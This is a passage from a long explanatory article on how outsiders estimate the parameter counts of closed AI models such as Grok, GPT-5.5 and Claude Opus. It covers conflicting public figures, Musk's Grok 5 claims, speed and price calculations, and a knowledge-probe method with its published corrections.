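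There was a similar story about GPT-5.5 a few months earlier. *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release*, from Lao Guo's Learning Space, reported that OpenAI had released Spud as GPT-6 on April 14, 2026, with 5 to 6 trillion parameters. OpenAI actually released Spud as GPT-5.5 on April 23, so the report had the name and date wrong even though it was detailed enough to include benchmark results and a training cost.

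For several closed models, more than one figure is in circulation:

| Model | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 200 billion (*Models Table*) | 300 billion (MEDEC) |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion (newsletter at launch) | 3 trillion (Musk) |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 trillion (*Models Table*) | 5–6 trillion (Lao Guo's Learning Space) |
| Claude Mythos | 8 trillion for Mythos 5 (钛媒体) | 10 trillion for Mythos Preview (*Models Table*) |

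The figures in each row differ by a factor of two or less, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are correct, because the sources are not independent. Trackers use rumours and news reports, and writers take numbers from trackers, so their figures can be similar without anyone knowing the true size.

### What regulators can see

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes each model's architecture and number of parameters. They must provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities that need it for their work.

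The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, includes a form that developers can use for this documentation. On it, they report the total number of parameters to at least two significant figures. A developer with a 1.76-trillion-parameter model would have to report 1.8 trillion or a more exact figure, which is far more precise than "trillions" or a tracker's estimate. That would also be precise enough to distinguish most of the competing figures in the table above.

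Regulators have to protect trade secrets, so the completed form doesn't become public. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data, but this can be vague. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists more than one million hours each of audio and video. That is the highest of the three ranges available, so two million hours of video would be reported the same way as a hundred million.

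## What became of the claim that Grok 5 would have six trillion parameters?

Unlike most heads of AI companies, Elon Musk states the sizes of his models in public. On November 14, 2025, he told investors at Baron Capital's annual conference that Grok 5, which his company xAI had begun to train, would have 6 trillion parameters. He also promised that it would follow live video and come out within months. More than a year later, the public still couldn't use it and xAI hadn't published its size.

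### What Musk told the investors

Musk was speaking to Ron Baron, an investor who said he and his funds had put about $350 million into X and xAI. According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, Baron asked whether there was a breakthrough behind Grok 5 or just more speed and data. Musk first said that Grok 5 was "a 6 trillion parameter model", whereas Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on one with 3 trillion. He added that it would have much more intelligence per gigabyte than Grok 4. A model's size in gigabytes depends on its weights, so he was claiming that Grok 5 would have twice as many weights and that each would contribute more intelligence.

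He said Grok 5 would accept text, pictures, video and audio, and would understand video in real time. He said no other AI could do this, but ChatGPT and Gemini already had live camera modes. He considered real-time video understanding a requirement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at intellectual work in general. xAI also had live information from posts on X, which he called by far the best source of real-time data in the world.

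Musk expected a release in the first quarter of 2026 and thought Grok 5 would be the smartest AI on every metric, but immediately added, "I might be wrong". He put the chance that it would be AGI at about 10%, a gut estimate that he jokingly attributed to his "biological neural network".

Musk could have known Grok 5's planned size exactly, because engineers choose the number of parameters before they start training, but he couldn't know how the model would compare with ones his competitors hadn't released. The release date depended on the training going well. He had already postponed it once, after writing on August 7, 2025, that Grok 5 would be out before the end of that year.

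### How the claim hardened

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported that Musk had "confirmed" that Grok 5 was in training and scheduled for early 2026, with "a staggering 6 trillion parameters". The day after the conference, a user on X concluded that Grok 5 had trained on twice as much data as Grok 4. That doesn't follow, because a developer can double the parameters without adding any data.

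In January 2026 the same figure came back as a leak. Julian Goldie, a search-marketing consultant, posted a clip on X from a YouTube channel called Next Level AI, with a list of what "the Grok 5 leak" revealed: 6 trillion parameters, native video understanding, a context window of 1.5 million tokens, live data from X and training on 200,000 GPUs. IBTimes UK's *Grok 5 Leak Reveals an AI So Large* turned this into a news story, which mentions that the clip's host was AI-generated.

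Musk had made three of the five points at a conference seven weeks earlier. IBTimes UK acknowledged that those remarks were behind most of the excitement and that nobody could test the model yet. But a reader who saw only the headline would think someone inside xAI had independently confirmed the 6 trillion figure.

The details that the article adds to what Musk said at the conference are no more convincing. It reports that the 200,000 GPUs use nearly a gigawatt, or nearly 5 kilowatts each, which is more than twice what one of these chips needs, even with its share of the cooling. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists a context window of 2 million tokens for an interim version of Grok 4 that xAI released in April 2026, which is larger than the one the article gives for Grok 5.

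The number changed in the spring. Musk said on April 8 that xAI was training seven models at Colossus II, its newer data centre near Memphis, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He didn't say which would become Grok 5, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). The software company MindStudio nevertheless put "Grok 5 at 10 Trillion Parameters" in the headline of *xAI's Grok Roadmap* (2026).

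Musk's claim about AGI also changed as it was repeated. MindStudio reported that when someone asked him whether one of the models on his roadmap would achieve AGI, he replied "Grok 5". The technology site BestHub reported that he had posted "Grok 5 is AGI". His reply was a prediction about an unfinished model, but BestHub's version makes it sound as if the model had already achieved AGI.

### The models that came out instead

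While Grok 5 was in training, xAI released a series of smaller models. Musk gave a size for many of them:

| Date of statement | Model | Parameters | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Removed from xAI's developer service in May 2026 |
| Nov 2025 | Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Unreleased in December 2026 |
| Apr 2026 | Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3 | 0.5 trillion | Available in April 2026 |
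| Apr 2026 | Two models in training | 6 and 10 trillion | Not matched to a product name |
| May 2026 | "Next-generation models" (prospectus) | "Multiple trillions" | No figure for Grok 5 |
| Jun 2026 | Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Released in July 2026 |
| Jul 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 2.1 trillion | Planned for some weeks after August 7 |
| Sep 2026 | Grok 4.8 | 2.5 trillion | In testing in December 2026 |

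Grok 4.20 was xAI's flagship in mid-April, two weeks after Musk's deadline for Grok 5. On Google's cloud service, it accepted text and images but not recorded or live video.

After Grok 4, Grok 4.5 is the largest model in the table that the public could definitely use. On June 28 Musk announced that SpaceX and Tesla were testing it privately. Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla* reported that it was built on V9, a new 1.5-trillion-parameter base model, with additional training data from the coding tool Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the public launch on July 8 and quoted Musk's description of it as "an Opus-class model", comparable to Anthropic's Claude Opus. It came without a model card, according to Park's *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (2026), so its size, like the others, rests on Musk's word.

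In late July Musk announced Grok 4.7, with 2.1 trillion parameters (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk says Grok 4.6 is weeks away*). By September he was describing a Grok 4.8 with 2.5 trillion. If all of his numbers are right, every later version of Grok 4 in the table is smaller than the original Grok 4.

### Can 3 trillion and 0.5 trillion both be right?

A drop from 3 trillion parameters in Grok 4 to half a trillion in Grok 4.20 would be surprising if they were two versions of one model. The simplest explanation is that they are different models with similar names. A company that has trained a very large model may well prefer to sell a smaller one that is cheaper to run, especially if better data and training have made up for the difference in size.

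A report by the technology site Noqta (2026) gives some support for this. It describes V9 as roughly three times the size of "V8-small", the base of earlier Grok 4 variants. A third of 1.5 trillion is 0.5 trillion, which matches Musk's figure for Grok 4.20 and 4.3. The name "small" also suggests that xAI had, or planned, a larger V8. However, the report doesn't identify that larger model as the 3-trillion-parameter one, and its numbers may come from Musk's posts.

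Alternatively, 3 trillion could be the total and 0.5 trillion the active count of the same mixture-of-experts model. Its active share would then be 17%, which is possible but about three times the median in Raschka's list of such models. The larger problem is that Musk gave the 0.5 trillion as part of a series that continued with 1 trillion for Grok 4.4 and 1.5 trillion for Grok 4.5. If these were all active counts, Grok 4.5 would use 14 times as many weights per token as Kimi K3. Yet xAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5, less than Moonshot charges for K3. xAI could be selling at a loss, but 1.5 trillion is much more likely to be the total.

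One of the figures may also be wrong. Musk was speaking from memory in the interview, and the phrase "based on a 3 trillion parameter model" could describe a smaller model that xAI had trained to imitate the large one.

xAI could settle the matter by releasing the weights of Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, as it did for Grok-1, or a model card for each that gives the total and active parameter counts. Without these, outsiders could have compared the two models' speed and knowledge of obscure facts side by side, but that has become harder. Willison quotes a notice from xAI that it would withdraw grok-3 and grok-4-0709, the original Grok 4, from its developer service on May 15, 2026. Researchers now have to rely on measurements and answers saved before then.

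### What SpaceX told its shareholders

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. On May 20 it disclosed its filing for a public share sale, as Axios reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Musk had by then talked publicly about models of 6 and 10 trillion parameters, but the filing contained neither number. SpaceX wrote in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1, that it expected the training of next-generation models "to scale toward multiple trillions of parameters".

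| | Musk's interview, November 2025 | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 6 trillion for Grok 5 | "Multiple trillions" for next-generation models |
| Video | Real-time understanding that no other AI has | Better "multimodal integration" |
| Live data | X is by far the best source in the world | X gives Grok an advantage, with limits on some content |
| Intelligence | Smartest on every metric, 10% chance of AGI | Scaling "could represent a step change" |

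The prospectus's wording would arguably fit a model with 2.5 trillion, 6 trillion or 10 trillion parameters, so it is consistent with Musk's claim but adds no evidence for it.

It also fits poorly with Musk's figure of 3 trillion parameters for Grok 4. SpaceX named Grok 4 as the current version and presented "multiple trillions" as a goal for the next generation, but if Musk's figure was right, xAI had already reached it. The passage makes more sense if SpaceX meant the half-trillion-parameter versions that xAI was selling that spring, though SpaceX may not have checked the passage against what Musk had said six months earlier.

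SpaceX was more specific about other figures. It reported that its two Colossus sites together provide about 1.0 gigawatt of computing power, that it brought the first part of Colossus II online in 91 days, and that 117 million people a month used Grok's AI features. The company could count these things, but the size of an unreleased model could still change, and SpaceX may also have wanted to keep it from competitors.

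It also had a legal reason for caution. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its registration statement, usually without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the directors and the banks that sell the shares. Investors who sued over a remark in an interview would generally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Congress has given companies some protection for forecasts that turn out wrong, but not for forecasts made in initial public offerings.

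So a company has a lot to lose by putting "6 trillion" in a prospectus if it might release a model of a different size. An investor who bought shares because of that figure would have had to get it somewhere else, and SpaceX stated that it hadn't authorised anyone to give investors information beyond the prospectus and related documents. It also warned investors that its forward-looking statements were uncertain.

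This careful wording became firmer in the press. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reported that SpaceX described the planned increase in parameters as a "step change" in reasoning and intelligence, but SpaceX wrote, at least in the June version, only that it "could" be one.

### Grok 5 in December 2026

By early December 2026, xAI still hadn't released Grok 5, and even Grok 4.8 was available only in test versions. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, found no official launch date or benchmark results for Grok 4.8 as of December 6. When asked in November whether Grok 4.8 was as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Musk answered "Not as good" and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece, but said Grok 5 should beat it. On November 10, according to 凤凰网, he thought this might take another two or three months, which would mean a release in January or February 2027, more than a year after his first deadline.

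It isn't clear how far the training had got in the meantime. Musk said in November 2025 that it had begun. SpaceX wrote in one part of the prospectus that Colossus II was already training Grok 5, but in another part it wrote that the site's next expansion was designed to do so. xAI may have started on the hardware it had and postponed the main run until the expansion was ready, or it may have restarted the training.

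The plans for the model also changed. In August 2026 Musk said that Grok 5 would train on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, to make it the best AI engineer in the world. In December he said that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting xAI's software for training and running models. Grok 5 could therefore differ a good deal from the model he described to Baron when it comes out, even if it has the same number of parameters. 凤凰网 reported on December 7 that xAI had still not published Grok 5's total size, active parameters or training compute.

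## Can a model's size be worked out from its speed and price?

Anyone who pays for a closed model can time how fast it writes, and its price is public. Both depend partly on how many weights the chips have to handle, so outsiders can try to estimate the model's size from them. This usually gives an upper limit rather than a measurement, because hardware restricts how fast a company can run a large model, but the company could also be running a small one slowly or charging a lot for it.

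### From speed to weights

A chip keeps the weights in its memory and has to move the ones it needs to its arithmetic units each time the model writes a token. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can move them. If a single user has the chips to themselves,

speed ≤ (number of chips × memory bandwidth) ÷ (bytes per weight × active parameters).

NVIDIA's H100 can read 3.3 terabytes a second, so eight of them can read 26.4. At 8 bits per weight, they have to read 405 gigabytes for every token Llama 3.1 405B generates, which limits it to 65 tokens a second.

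By this formula, eighty H100s would be ten times as fast, but in practice they aren't, because the chips share the work of each layer and have to combine their results before starting the next one. Erdil (2025) calculated how long this takes in *Inference economics of language models*. In a simple version of the calculation, the chips exchange results four times per layer, and with n chips each exchange takes about 2 × (√n − 1) microseconds. More chips shorten the reading but lengthen the exchanges, so beyond a certain number, adding more slows the model down. Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM would be fastest on 79 H100s, which could write at most 86 tokens a second.

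With the best number of chips, a dense model's speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of its size. The fastest published times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters fit this rule well, at 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. But the rule makes size hard to infer from speed, because if better software doubles a model's speed, the model will look a quarter of its real size.

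### Sharing the chips among users

Serving one user at a time would be very expensive, so providers process many requests together in a batch. In each step, the chips read each weight once and use it for every user's next token. Extra users add almost no time until the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. By Erdil's formula, a dense model with 16-bit weights reaches that point on H100s at about 300 users.

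The savings are smaller in practice. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment with a medical model, WiNGPT, in which a sixfold increase in simultaneous requests, from 8 to 48, made each token only 2.6 times cheaper.

In an MoE model, different users' tokens go to different experts, so a larger batch makes the chips read more of the model. If the router picks k of n experts and chooses them evenly and independently for each of b users, the expected share of experts read in a step is

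1 − (1 − k/n)ᵇ.

DeepSeek V4-Pro uses 6 of 384 experts per layer for each token. One user therefore needs 1.6% of the experts at each step, while 10 users together need 15%, 100 need 79% and 300 need 99%. At 4 bits per weight, the chips read about 25 gigabytes per step for one user but nearly all 0.8 terabytes for 300. For a busy service, the speed formula therefore has to use a number close to the total parameter count instead of the active parameters.

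### From price to weights

The price gives a second limit on how long a step can take. Each step produces one token per user, and the income from those tokens, minus the provider's margin, has to pay for the chips:

time per step ≤ (cost per token × users in the batch) ÷ (chip cost per second).

Multiplying that time by the memory bandwidth gives the number of bytes the chips could have read, and dividing that by the bytes per weight gives the maximum number of weights. The price is public, but estimating size from it also requires the margin, the chip cost and the number of users, which are guesses.

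### The 2024 estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In December 2024, the research group Epoch AI published estimates of this kind in *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024). Erdil started from the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, then used an internal Epoch model to estimate the speed and cost of running GPT-4, and scaled-down copies of it, on NVIDIA H200 chips at $3 an hour each.

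OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo had reached at most about 55 tokens a second and cost $30 per million. To run comfortably above 100 tokens a second with a plausible markup, GPT-4o had to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size, or 225 billion parameters. Erdil rounded this to 200 billion and said it could easily be off by a factor of two, which gives a range of about 100 to 400 billion.

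Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. Erdil thought a very well optimised service might run the original GPT-4 at that speed and price and just break even. Anthropic probably made a good profit, so Sonnet had to be considerably smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also kept its speed with prompts of 100,000 tokens, and Erdil settled on a guess of about 400 billion parameters.

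Scaling GPT-4 down assumes that the newer models had a similar design. Erdil's more detailed model from 2025 shows why this matters. It predicts the following for H100s at $2 an hour, with a small model helping to draft the text:

| Model | Total | Active | Tokens per second | Chip cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 70 billion | 107 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 61 | $1.31 |
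| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 (leaked design) | 1.8 trillion | 280 billion | 61 | $4.53 |

DeepSeek V3 is nearly ten times the size of Llama 3 70B but slightly faster. GPT-4 has more than four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but runs at the same speed. Their costs differ more, but partly because Erdil assumed 16-bit weights for GPT-4 and 8-bit weights for the other models.

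### The same calculation for Claude Opus 5

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model that Opus 5.5 has since followed, generates 54.1 tokens a second, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It costs $25 per million output tokens, according to Epoch AI.

Outsiders don't know which chips serve a given request. Suppose one NVIDIA GB200 rack serves it, with 72 chips, 13.4 terabytes of fast memory and a combined bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a model of such systems to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5. In that fit, the chips achieved 30% of their nominal bandwidth, and communication and other delays added 5 milliseconds to each step.

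At 54.1 tokens a second, a step takes 18.5 milliseconds, which leaves 13.5 for reading. The rack can then read

13.5 ms × 576 TB/s × 30% ≈ 2.3 terabytes,

or 4.7 trillion weights at 4 bits each.

For the price, suppose that half of the $25 pays for chips, each chip costs $3 an hour, as in Erdil's estimate, and 100 users share the rack. The rack then costs 6 cents a second, and each step brings in an eighth of a cent for chips, which covers 20.8 milliseconds of rack time. Subtracting the 5 milliseconds of delays leaves 15.8 milliseconds, which limits the model to 5.5 trillion weights.

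The two ceilings agree only because of the assumed number of users. With 200 users instead of 100, the ceiling based on price rises to 12.7 trillion parameters. Because equally reasonable assumptions give very different answers, neither ceiling supports the figure of 5 trillion parameters that Musk and the *Models Table* gave for Claude Opus, although both are close to it.

Speed and price can even give conflicting estimates of a model's size. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists that model at 62.2 tokens a second and $50 per million output tokens. The model is faster than Opus 5, which would suggest it is smaller, but also more expensive, which would suggest it is larger.

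### A test on a model of known size

DeepSeek V4-Pro is a good test because many companies run the same 1.6 trillion weights. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro (Reasoning, Max Effort) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* compares nine hosts. The fastest generated text 4.3 times as fast as the slowest, and the highest average price was 10.9 times the lowest.

Treating each host as if it were running an unknown model on one GB200 rack gives these ceilings:

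| Host | Tokens per second | Ceiling at one token per step | Ceiling at three tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfra | 38 | 7.4 trillion | 26 trillion |
| DeepSeek | 63 | 3.8 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Microsoft Azure | 80 | 2.6 trillion | 11 trillion |
| Makora | 162 | 0.4 trillion | 4.7 trillion |

The third column assumes that the model writes one token per user in each step. On that assumption, Makora's ceiling is a quarter of the true size, so at least one assumption must be wrong for that host. Makora may use drafting, which yields several tokens per step, or small batches, which require reading fewer experts. If we assume three tokens per step instead, every ceiling is above 1.6 trillion parameters, but DeepInfra's is 16 times too high.

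The estimate also changes when a host speeds up its service. Artificial Analysis's later *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424 (High) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* lists Azure at 172 tokens a second, up from 80, and Nebius at 148, up from 63, for the same April version of the model. Assuming one token per step, the upper limit on the model's size calculated from Azure's speed would fall from 2.6 trillion parameters to 0.3 trillion.

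As with V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5's speed depends on the host. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.5 (Non-reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows a sevenfold difference among the five fastest hosts, from 372 tokens a second to 54.

The speed of closed models varies less from one cloud to another. Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 54 tokens a second on Amazon, 51 on Azure and 50 on Anthropic's own service. The hardware may be similar, or the operators may be aiming for a particular speed. If they are aiming for a particular speed, the measurement mostly reflects how many users they choose to put in a batch.

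Prices are no steadier a guide to a model's size. DeepSeek charged $0.87 per million output tokens for the April version of V4-Pro. If half of that paid for chips and each rack served 100 users, each step could take only 0.7 milliseconds, less than the 5 milliseconds of fixed delays. DeepSeek must have had far more users per rack, cheaper hardware or a thinner margin. It then raised the price to $3.96 with the August release, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, although the model's size was the same apart from an optional drafting module. Willison noted that Google likewise scheduled its prices for Gemini 4 Carbon and Argon to double on December 1, 2026.

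Across many models, price still gives some indication of size. Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti compared input prices with parameter counts for models of known size and found a positive correlation, with a moderate fit. Applying their trend to closed models would be risky. Competition between hosts pushes the price of an open-weight model towards cost, whereas Artificial Analysis lists the same average price for Opus 5 at Anthropic, Amazon and Google.

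### How far each assumption moves the answer

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the Opus 5 calculation.

| Assumption | Ceiling on weights |
|---|---|
| **From speed:** 4-bit weights, one token per step | 4.7 trillion |
| 8-bit weights | 2.3 trillion |
| Drafting, three tokens per step | 17 trillion |
| Special hardware, two to three times as fast | 11–17 trillion |
| Reasoning time mistaken for slow writing | 26 trillion |
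| **From price:** half the price pays for chips | 5.5 trillion |
| No profit margin | 13 trillion |
| 80% margin | 1.2 trillion |

Quantising a model from 8 bits to 4 doubles the ceiling, because the chips can read twice as many weights in the same time. Quantisation has a smaller effect on speed. Erdil's model predicts 83 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, 99 at 8 bits and 122 at 4 bits, so an outsider can't easily tell from the speed which format a provider uses.

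In drafting, also called speculative decoding, the large model keeps the small model's tokens only up to its first rejection, where it substitutes one of its own. If the large model accepts each token with probability a, a draft of g tokens yields on average

(1 − aᵍ) ÷ (1 − a) tokens per step.

With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of acceptance, writing speed rises by a factor of 2.95. Epoch AI also estimates a factor of about three for the best current systems, and thinks most major providers use drafting. The ceilings for Opus 5 that assume no drafting are therefore probably too low, if the other assumptions hold.

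Size estimates can be too low or too high when a model runs on special hardware. Chips from the company Groq each have up to 80 terabytes a second of bandwidth, 24 times that of an H100, but Erdil found that Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best one on NVIDIA chips. Someone who didn't know a model ran on Groq's chips would underestimate its size, but using the chips' full bandwidth in the formula would give too high a figure.

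A provider can also sell the same model at different speeds. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 has a fast mode that runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed. At 135 tokens a second, the ceiling would be 0.8 trillion parameters instead of 4.7 trillion.

The margin is hard to pin down even for an open-weight model, because it's unclear which tokens the reported cost covers. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B200* reports a cost of $0.30 per million tokens, based on requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. Hosts charged $2.60 to $3.96 per million output tokens in November, according to DeepInfra (2026). If the $0.30 covers output tokens alone, the markup is about ninefold or more. If it is an average over input and output, the cost could be as high as $2.70 per million output tokens, and the hosts would depend on input charges to make a profit.

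Before they start to answer, reasoning models write tokens that the user may never see. In the Artificial Analysis test, Opus 5 took 31.3 seconds to reach the first token of its answer. A 500-token answer would then take another 9.2 seconds. Dividing the 500 visible tokens by the whole 40.5 seconds would give 12 tokens a second and a ceiling of 26 trillion weights. Comparing the price per answer causes a similar problem, since Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that models differ greatly in how many tokens they use for the same question.

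Long prompts also increase the amount of data the chips must read, because they have to fetch each user's key-value cache along with the weights. The weights of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, take up 244 gigabytes at 16 bits. The cache for a 100,000-token prompt takes up 36 gigabytes, so with seven users at that length, the caches are larger than the weights. DeepSeek V3's cache is about a sixth as large per token.

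### Active or total parameters?

For a busy MoE service, the speed and price of output mainly constrain estimates of the total parameter count, since a large batch uses most of the experts in every step. They hardly constrain estimates of the active count. With 100 users, the assumed rack has enough arithmetic capacity to run Opus 5 at its measured speed even if the model has 40 trillion active parameters.

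The cost of processing input depends more on the number of active parameters. The model processes thousands of prompt tokens at once, so the chips read each weight once for all of them and spend most of the time on arithmetic. V4-Pro needs 98 billion operations per token. At 65% of a GB200 chip's 4-bit speed and $3 an hour, a million input tokens would cost little more than a cent, excluding the computation needed to compare tokens with each other. DeepSeek charged 43 cents even before it raised its prices. Working backwards from that price gives a ceiling of 1.7 trillion active parameters, far above the actual 49 billion.

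Comparing two models from the same company may work better, because some of the unknowns cancel out. Epoch AI measured how long Claude models take to start answering prompts of 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. Each additional 10,000 tokens added 0.218 seconds for Opus 5 and 0.129 seconds for Sonnet 5. If Anthropic runs both on the same number and type of chips, with similar efficiency, Opus does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic per token and probably has about 1.7 times as many active parameters. Their total parameter counts could still differ by much more. Testing how many questions about obscure facts each model answers correctly is a more promising way to compare totals, because the results don't depend on the hardware.

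## Can a model's size be worked out from its answers?

A model can calculate 17 × 24 from rules it has learned, but it can only guess the year a small university in Indonesia opened unless it stored that fact during training. Stored facts take up weights, so a model that has stored a great many must be large. The number of obscure facts a model can recall is therefore a possible measure of its size.

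*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites two measurements of how much information a model can store per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li tested models on artificial facts and found that they could store about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, because there are roughly 500 possible years and nine yes-or-no questions can distinguish 512. At 2 bits per parameter, a model needs four or five parameters to store the year.

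These capacities alone aren't enough to calculate a model's size. At 9 bits per answer, a model could store the answers to all 1,400 questions in Li's test in about 6,300 weights. But the questions cover only a sample of the facts a model has learned, and nobody knows how many others there are. Li therefore gave the test to models of known size first and used their scores to interpret those of closed models.

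### A test with seven tiers

Li, who works at Pine AI, published the test in April 2026. It has seven tiers of 200 questions, from common knowledge to facts that hardly anyone has written about. Li used a language model to write most of the easy questions. Since a model can only generate questions about facts it has learned, Li took the hard ones from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists' publications.

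Li used six reference models to sort the questions into tiers. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest reference model that answers it correctly. Li dropped questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

| Tier | First reference model to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? |
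| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | When was Hunan Normal University founded? |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size secret) | When was Universitas Imelda Medan founded? |
| 7 | None | In what country is Tadekho Hill? |

In the April version, a correct answer scored one point, "I don't know" scored zero and a wrong answer scored minus one. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, marked the answers. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

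Some facts appear all over the web, but most appear on only a few pages. Larger models remember more of the rare ones. As models grow, their score on each tier stays low, then climbs and levels off, and each harder tier starts to climb at a larger size. The average of the seven curves is close to a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale. Li fitted that line to 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

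score = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132,

where N is the total number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters scores 14.7 percentage points higher on average. The line accounts for 92% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.917).

### From a score to a size

To estimate the size of a closed model, we solve the equation for N:

N = 10^((score − 0.132) ÷ 0.147).

GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, so the exponent is 0.587 ÷ 0.147 = 3.99, which gives about 9.8 trillion parameters. Li's published figure is 9.7 trillion, and the difference comes from rounding. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.0%, which gives the 5.3 trillion that Thompson cited.

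Small errors in the score become large errors in the size. If a score is five points too high, the estimate is too high by a factor of

10^(0.05 ÷ 0.147) ≈ 2.2.

A model gains five points by correctly answering 70 questions it would otherwise have declined, or 35 it would otherwise have got wrong. Open models of the same size often differ by that much. Li's 90% prediction interval, which should contain a new model's score nine times out of ten, extends about seven points either side of the line. Seven points corresponds to a factor of three in size, so the interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters.

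Li also removed each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The typical error was a factor of 1.59, and 88% of the estimates were within a factor of three. The worst estimate was 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's Nemotron-70B. Li attributes the error to NVIDIA's heavy post-training, the stage in which developers teach a finished base model how to respond.

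A few closed models allow a comparison with a figure from another source:

| Model | Size according to another source | Li's April estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 1 trillion (Alibaba) | 685 billion | 229 billion – 2.0 trillion |
| GPT-4 | 1.76 trillion (leak) | 666 billion | 223 billion – 2.0 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion (Musk) | 2.1 trillion | 715 billion – 6.3 trillion |
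| Grok 4 | 3 trillion (Musk) | 3.2 trillion | 1.1 – 9.4 trillion |

All four figures are within the intervals, but this test is easy to pass because the top of each interval is about nine times the bottom.

Li estimated 1.4 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4 and 3.2 trillion for Opus 4.1, though the two models are probably the same size. Anthropic described Opus 4.1 as a post-training update, and Li found that the models gave the same wrong answer to eight of the nine obscure questions they both got wrong. Models trained independently almost never do that. Further training of the same base model can apparently more than double its estimated size.

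### The undisclosed floor

Li directed a coding agent to run the experiments and write the paper, then published the results without outside review. Two other researchers soon reran the code and found that it contradicted the paper. According to the paper, a model could score below zero on a tier, but the code raised every negative tier score to zero.

Small models often guess at hard questions instead of declining to answer. They should have lost points for wrong answers, but the floor cancelled much of the loss. This raised the lower end of the line and made the line flatter, so a high score corresponded to a larger model than it should have.

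The two researchers also flagged 131 questions, or 9.4%, as ambiguous or wrong. Most were about computer scientists who shared a name with another established researcher. Without those questions or the floor, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. The researchers warned against treating 1.5 trillion as the model's real size and considered it evidence that the method is very sensitive to its setup.

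Li accepted the criticism and published results for different combinations of the penalty, the floor and the set of open models. The estimates ran from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 and from 1.7 to 3.6 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. Li conceded that the method couldn't yet measure closed models reliably and that the paper should have given a range instead of a single number.

### What the revision changed

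In a revised version from the summer of 2026, Li stopped penalising wrong answers. Tier scores can then no longer be negative, so it makes no difference whether there is a floor. Li also removed questions with errors, which left 1,311 according to the project's code page, Pine AI's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP)* (2026). The new line, fitted to 93 open models, is

score = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242.

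GPT-5.5 has now had these estimates:

| Analysis | Estimate for GPT-5.5 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
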